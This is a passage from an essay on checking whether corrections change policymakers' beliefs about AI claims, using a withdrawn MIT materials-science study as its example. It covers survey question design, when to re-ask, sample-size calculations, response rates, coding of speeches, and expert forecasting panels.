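These are good reasons to keep the minister's version short, but they don't justify reducing it to "low risk". The full report can go to specialists and the table to the minister's staff. The minister needs perhaps two sentences, with the date and the main reason in the same sentence as the verdict, so that anyone who copies the verdict is likely to copy them too. For METR's review, one sentence would almost be enough: "METR's best guess is that Anthropic's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe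 from misalignment, mainly because they weren't capable enough."

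## Checking whether beliefs have changed

A minister's staff may thank the sender for a correction and go on planning as before. To find out whether the correction worked, the sender has to ask them about the claim, preferably both before and after sending the correction, and compare their answers with those of people who didn't receive it.

### Questions about one claim

The questions below are for officials who fund research and concern the withdrawn MIT study of AI in materials science. They cover memory, belief, inference and choice. The memory question comes last because it would remind people of the correction. Nobody has validated these questions.

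1. Choice: "You have €10 million to divide between AI tools for materials laboratories, more laboratory staff, and an independent trial of the tools. How much would you give to each?"
2. Inference: "If every materials laboratory got the same AI tools, which scientists would gain most, and why?"
3. Belief: "From 0 to 100, how likely is it that each of these statements is true?"
4. Memory: "Do you know of anything that has happened to a study of AI in materials research since 2024? If so, what?"

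The belief question should include supported claims, and some of the statements should suggest that AI can do less than people think:

| Statement | Supported in December 2026? | Makes AI look |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable study found that an AI tool helped scientists discover 44% more materials | No | More capable |
| AI progress stalled in 2025 | No | Less capable |
| In 2026 an AI system proved a conjecture that had been open for more than twenty years | Yes | More capable |
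| In an experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without | Yes | Less capable |

Suppose an office rates the unsupported statements 60 on average and the supported ones 70. After a good correction, the averages might be 35 and 70. If they are instead 35 and 45, the office has only become more doubtful in general. Four statements are too few to tell these two results apart reliably, so a real questionnaire might need a dozen.

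The first statement is only about the study, so someone who accepts MIT's withdrawal should rate it close to zero. They could still reasonably think that AI speeds up materials research.

The budget question is harder to interpret because an official may want AI tools for other reasons. The amount means little until the sender compares it with what similar officials choose when they haven't seen the correction. Officials also lose nothing by answering carelessly. Vivalt and Coville dealt with this by promising to pick one participant's allocation at random and carry it out, which few ministries could do.

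People should also be able to answer "I don't know". In a conference poster, *Let Me Tell You That I Don't Know*, Newman and Mayo (2025) report that this option shows more accurately whether people recognise that they lack the relevant knowledge. It matters here because MIT offered no replacement figure, so an official who has to name a percentage may fall back on 44% just because it's the only number she has heard.

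### When to ask again

A sensible schedule is to ask before the correction, within a few days of it, two to four weeks later, and shortly before any decision that depends on the claim.

Asking people only once, straight after a correction, makes it look more effective than it is. In *You don’t have to tell a story!*, corrections had less effect at a delayed test than at an immediate one, and average memory scores were lower (0.62 versus 0.81). *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes an earlier experiment in which false beliefs returned over a month to the extent that people forgot the correction. Later rounds should therefore repeat the memory question. If people have returned to the false belief and forgotten the correction, a reminder may be enough.

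Asking only once, weeks later, can make a correction look less effective than it was. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, people relied on a false explanation much more after a week than they had at first, including people who had never read it. The researchers suggest that participants had forgotten the story's details and were judging by what seemed plausible. Many officials who never heard of the MIT study probably find large gains from AI plausible, so the sender has to question the comparison group again at the later date.

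Repeated questions can also act as reminders, so it helps to leave some people out of the early rounds. Someone has to recheck which answers are correct before each round, because a newer AI system may have made an unsupported statement true.

### How many people it takes

Suppose half of the officials who haven't seen a correction rely on the claim when they answer the inference question, and the correction lowers this to 30%. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that four out of five such studies would find a statistically significant difference. The number of people needed in each group is:

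n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the share who rely on the claim without the correction, q is the share with it, and m is the average of the two. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, n is about 93, or 186 people altogether. Halving the effect, so that q = 0.4, roughly quadruples n to about 390, or 780 people altogether.

Few surveys of politicians get that many answers. Morgan, Roman and colleagues (2023), in *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?*, had close to ideal conditions. New Jersey's legislature had voted 109 to two to order the survey, which took less than five minutes and asked nothing political. Even so, two rounds of emails got answers from only 24% of the 120 legislators. The researchers then called the offices of those who hadn't answered, which raised the total to 55%, though some of the increase may have come from asking a third time.

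The table shows how many invitations a study would need at the response rates of real surveys.

| Survey | Response rate | Invitations for 186 answers | Invitations for 780 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey legislators, after phone calls | 55% | 340 | 1,420 |
| Danish councillors comparing elder care suppliers | 36% | 510 | 2,140 |
| New Jersey legislators, email only | 24% | 780 | 3,250 |
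| State legislators corrected about the other party's voters | 7.8% | 2,380 | 10,000 |
| State legislators asked about AI policy | About 2% | 9,300 | 39,000 |

The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, too few to detect even the larger effect at the AI survey's response rate. New Jersey's 66 answers would make two groups of 33. A study of that size would detect a fall in reliance from 50% to 30% less than 40% of the time, and would reach 80% power only if reliance fell to about 18%.

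A null result from a small study is weak evidence that a correction failed. A positive result also needs caution, because a small study usually reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. Low power is common in political science, where Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues examined 16,649 tests and estimated that the median result had about 10% power.

### What a smaller office can do

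#### Ask the same people twice

People start with very different beliefs, but researchers can account for much of that variation by surveying the same people before and after a correction. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of r, the study needs roughly 1 − r² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.7, a study that would have needed 1,000 people needs about 510.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite a similar reduction in the sample needed to detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, from about 1,000 people to between 200 and 600. They also ran six experiments on 13,163 American adults to test whether asking beforehand distorts the result. Asking beforehand made the effects slightly smaller, perhaps because people like to seem consistent. Politicians may feel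 more pressure to seem consistent than the public does, so the distortion could be larger for them.

Even if the sender questions officials both before and after a correction, a comparison group is still needed, because officials' estimates may fall for another reason, such as news of a disappointing product. When no decision is imminent, the sender could correct half the offices now and the other half three weeks later, and question all of them before correcting the second half.

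#### Ask for a range of possibilities

An office could replace Vivalt and Coville's probability sliders with 20 counters and a sheet of paper. Suppose it asks an adviser how much AI tools increase the discovery of new materials. Before the correction, she puts 16 counters on 20–40% and two on each neighbouring range, 0–20% and 40–60%. Afterwards, she puts six on 20–40%, five on each neighbouring range, and two each on a fall of up to 20% and a rise of 60–80%. Her average is 30% both times, so asking only for her best guess would not show that she is now much less sure.

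Checking whether beliefs have changed takes time. After a pilot, Vivalt and Coville stopped letting people fill in the survey alone because unfamiliarity with the tablets made the answers noisier, and the median interview took 32 minutes. They also chose not to reward accuracy because they worried that policymakers would be afraid of giving a wrong answer. An adviser may have the same fear if the person who sent the correction also asks the questions, so a neutral colleague should ask them.

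#### Survey the staff

Staff are easier to reach than ministers, and they write the briefings. They may also be the only people who saw the correction. When Morgan and colleagues phoned legislators' offices, they learned that the legislators rarely checked their official email.

An aide's beliefs may not match the minister's. The aide may have accepted a correction without passing it on, or may give the answer she thinks the minister wants to hear. Anonymity would make her more candid, but it is hard to promise in an office of six people.

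#### Code speeches and documents

Coding means sorting each text into categories under written rules. For a withdrawn figure, the coder could record whether a speech:

- states the figure as fact
- gives it with a caveat
- mentions that it was withdrawn
- omits it but keeps a conclusion that depended on it
- covers the subject without either the figure or the conclusion

Two people should code each text separately, without knowing whether it came before or after the correction, and report how often they agreed. They should count only texts on the relevant subject, because a minister who stops talking about AI in science will also stop quoting the figure, whether or not the correction worked.

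Small numbers are a problem here too. Suppose the figure appears in six of a minister's 12 relevant speeches before a correction and in one of ten afterwards. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. Even that calculation assumes the speeches are independent, but speechwriters reuse text. It helps to track a second claim that nobody corrected, because if the minister drops both, a new speechwriter is a likelier explanation than the correction.

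A more basic limit of coding is that it measures what an office publishes, not what anyone there believes. A politician may drop a claim in public to avoid embarrassment and still use it in private. A coder counting only false statements would have recorded the Italian politicians who became vaguer after a public fact-check as successes. A politician may also stop believing a claim but keep repeating it because it's the party's position or because withdrawing it would weaken her in a negotiation. Sometimes a text just stays online, so the footnote on the European Central Bank's website is not evidence of what Lagarde now thinks about the MIT study.

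Coding is therefore most useful alongside private answers. If the 44% figure has disappeared from the speeches but the adviser still thinks it comes from a reliable study, it could easily return in a closed budget meeting. If she knows the figure is worthless but it keeps appearing, someone should look for the old briefing that the speechwriters are copying.

### Panels that track beliefs about AI

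No current survey seems to track the same politicians' or officials' beliefs about AI over time. Hatz and colleagues came fairly close by asking American local officials the same questions in 2022 and 2023. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. But each survey used a new sample, so the figures can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

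The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, and had reached its tenth survey by the time it published *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel began with 339 experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Most questions have fixed rules for deciding the answer, and the institute pays more for accurate forecasts.

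The 119 policy experts mostly work at think tanks and research organisations such as Brookings and RAND. They are people a minister might consult, so the panel can show whether the advice available to policymakers is changing, but not whether policymakers listen to it.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time, asking how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers changed more than the averages, which only a survey of the same people can show: 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

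But it can't show why they moved. The institute didn't give a random half of the panel a correction, and nobody knows which reports each person had read. The evidence also changed while the survey was open. Participants were forecasting the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, starting from a record of 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median forecast for the whole year was 3.4 hours, and some of them had presumably answered before seeing the new result.

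Events like this can serve as corrections, and the panel could be used to study their effects. At least half of the public participants had forecast 3 hours or less for the end of 2026, but METR's result had already passed that in May. The institute could check whether the people who guessed too low then raise their other AI forecasts more than the rest of the panel does.

The institute has also had to correct its own report. It had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and it mistakenly presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all see almost no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute revised both the report and the accompanying post after readers pointed this out, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's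 *Introducing LEAP*. A question meant to measure belief should ask about the claim itself, not about what other people will say.

LEAP has a similar response problem. Only about 11% of the policy experts it identified took part in the first three surveys. People linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Reweighting the answers to correct for this overrepresentation hardly changed the results.

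The institute could still run the missing experiment on its panel. If it sent a correction to a random half of its 339 experts, it would have 80% power to detect a fall in reliance from 50% to about 35%. With only the 119 policy experts, reliance would have to fall to about 25% to be detected with the same power. Using each person's earlier answers would make smaller falls detectable in both cases, but the result would still be about advisers at think tanks, not ministers.
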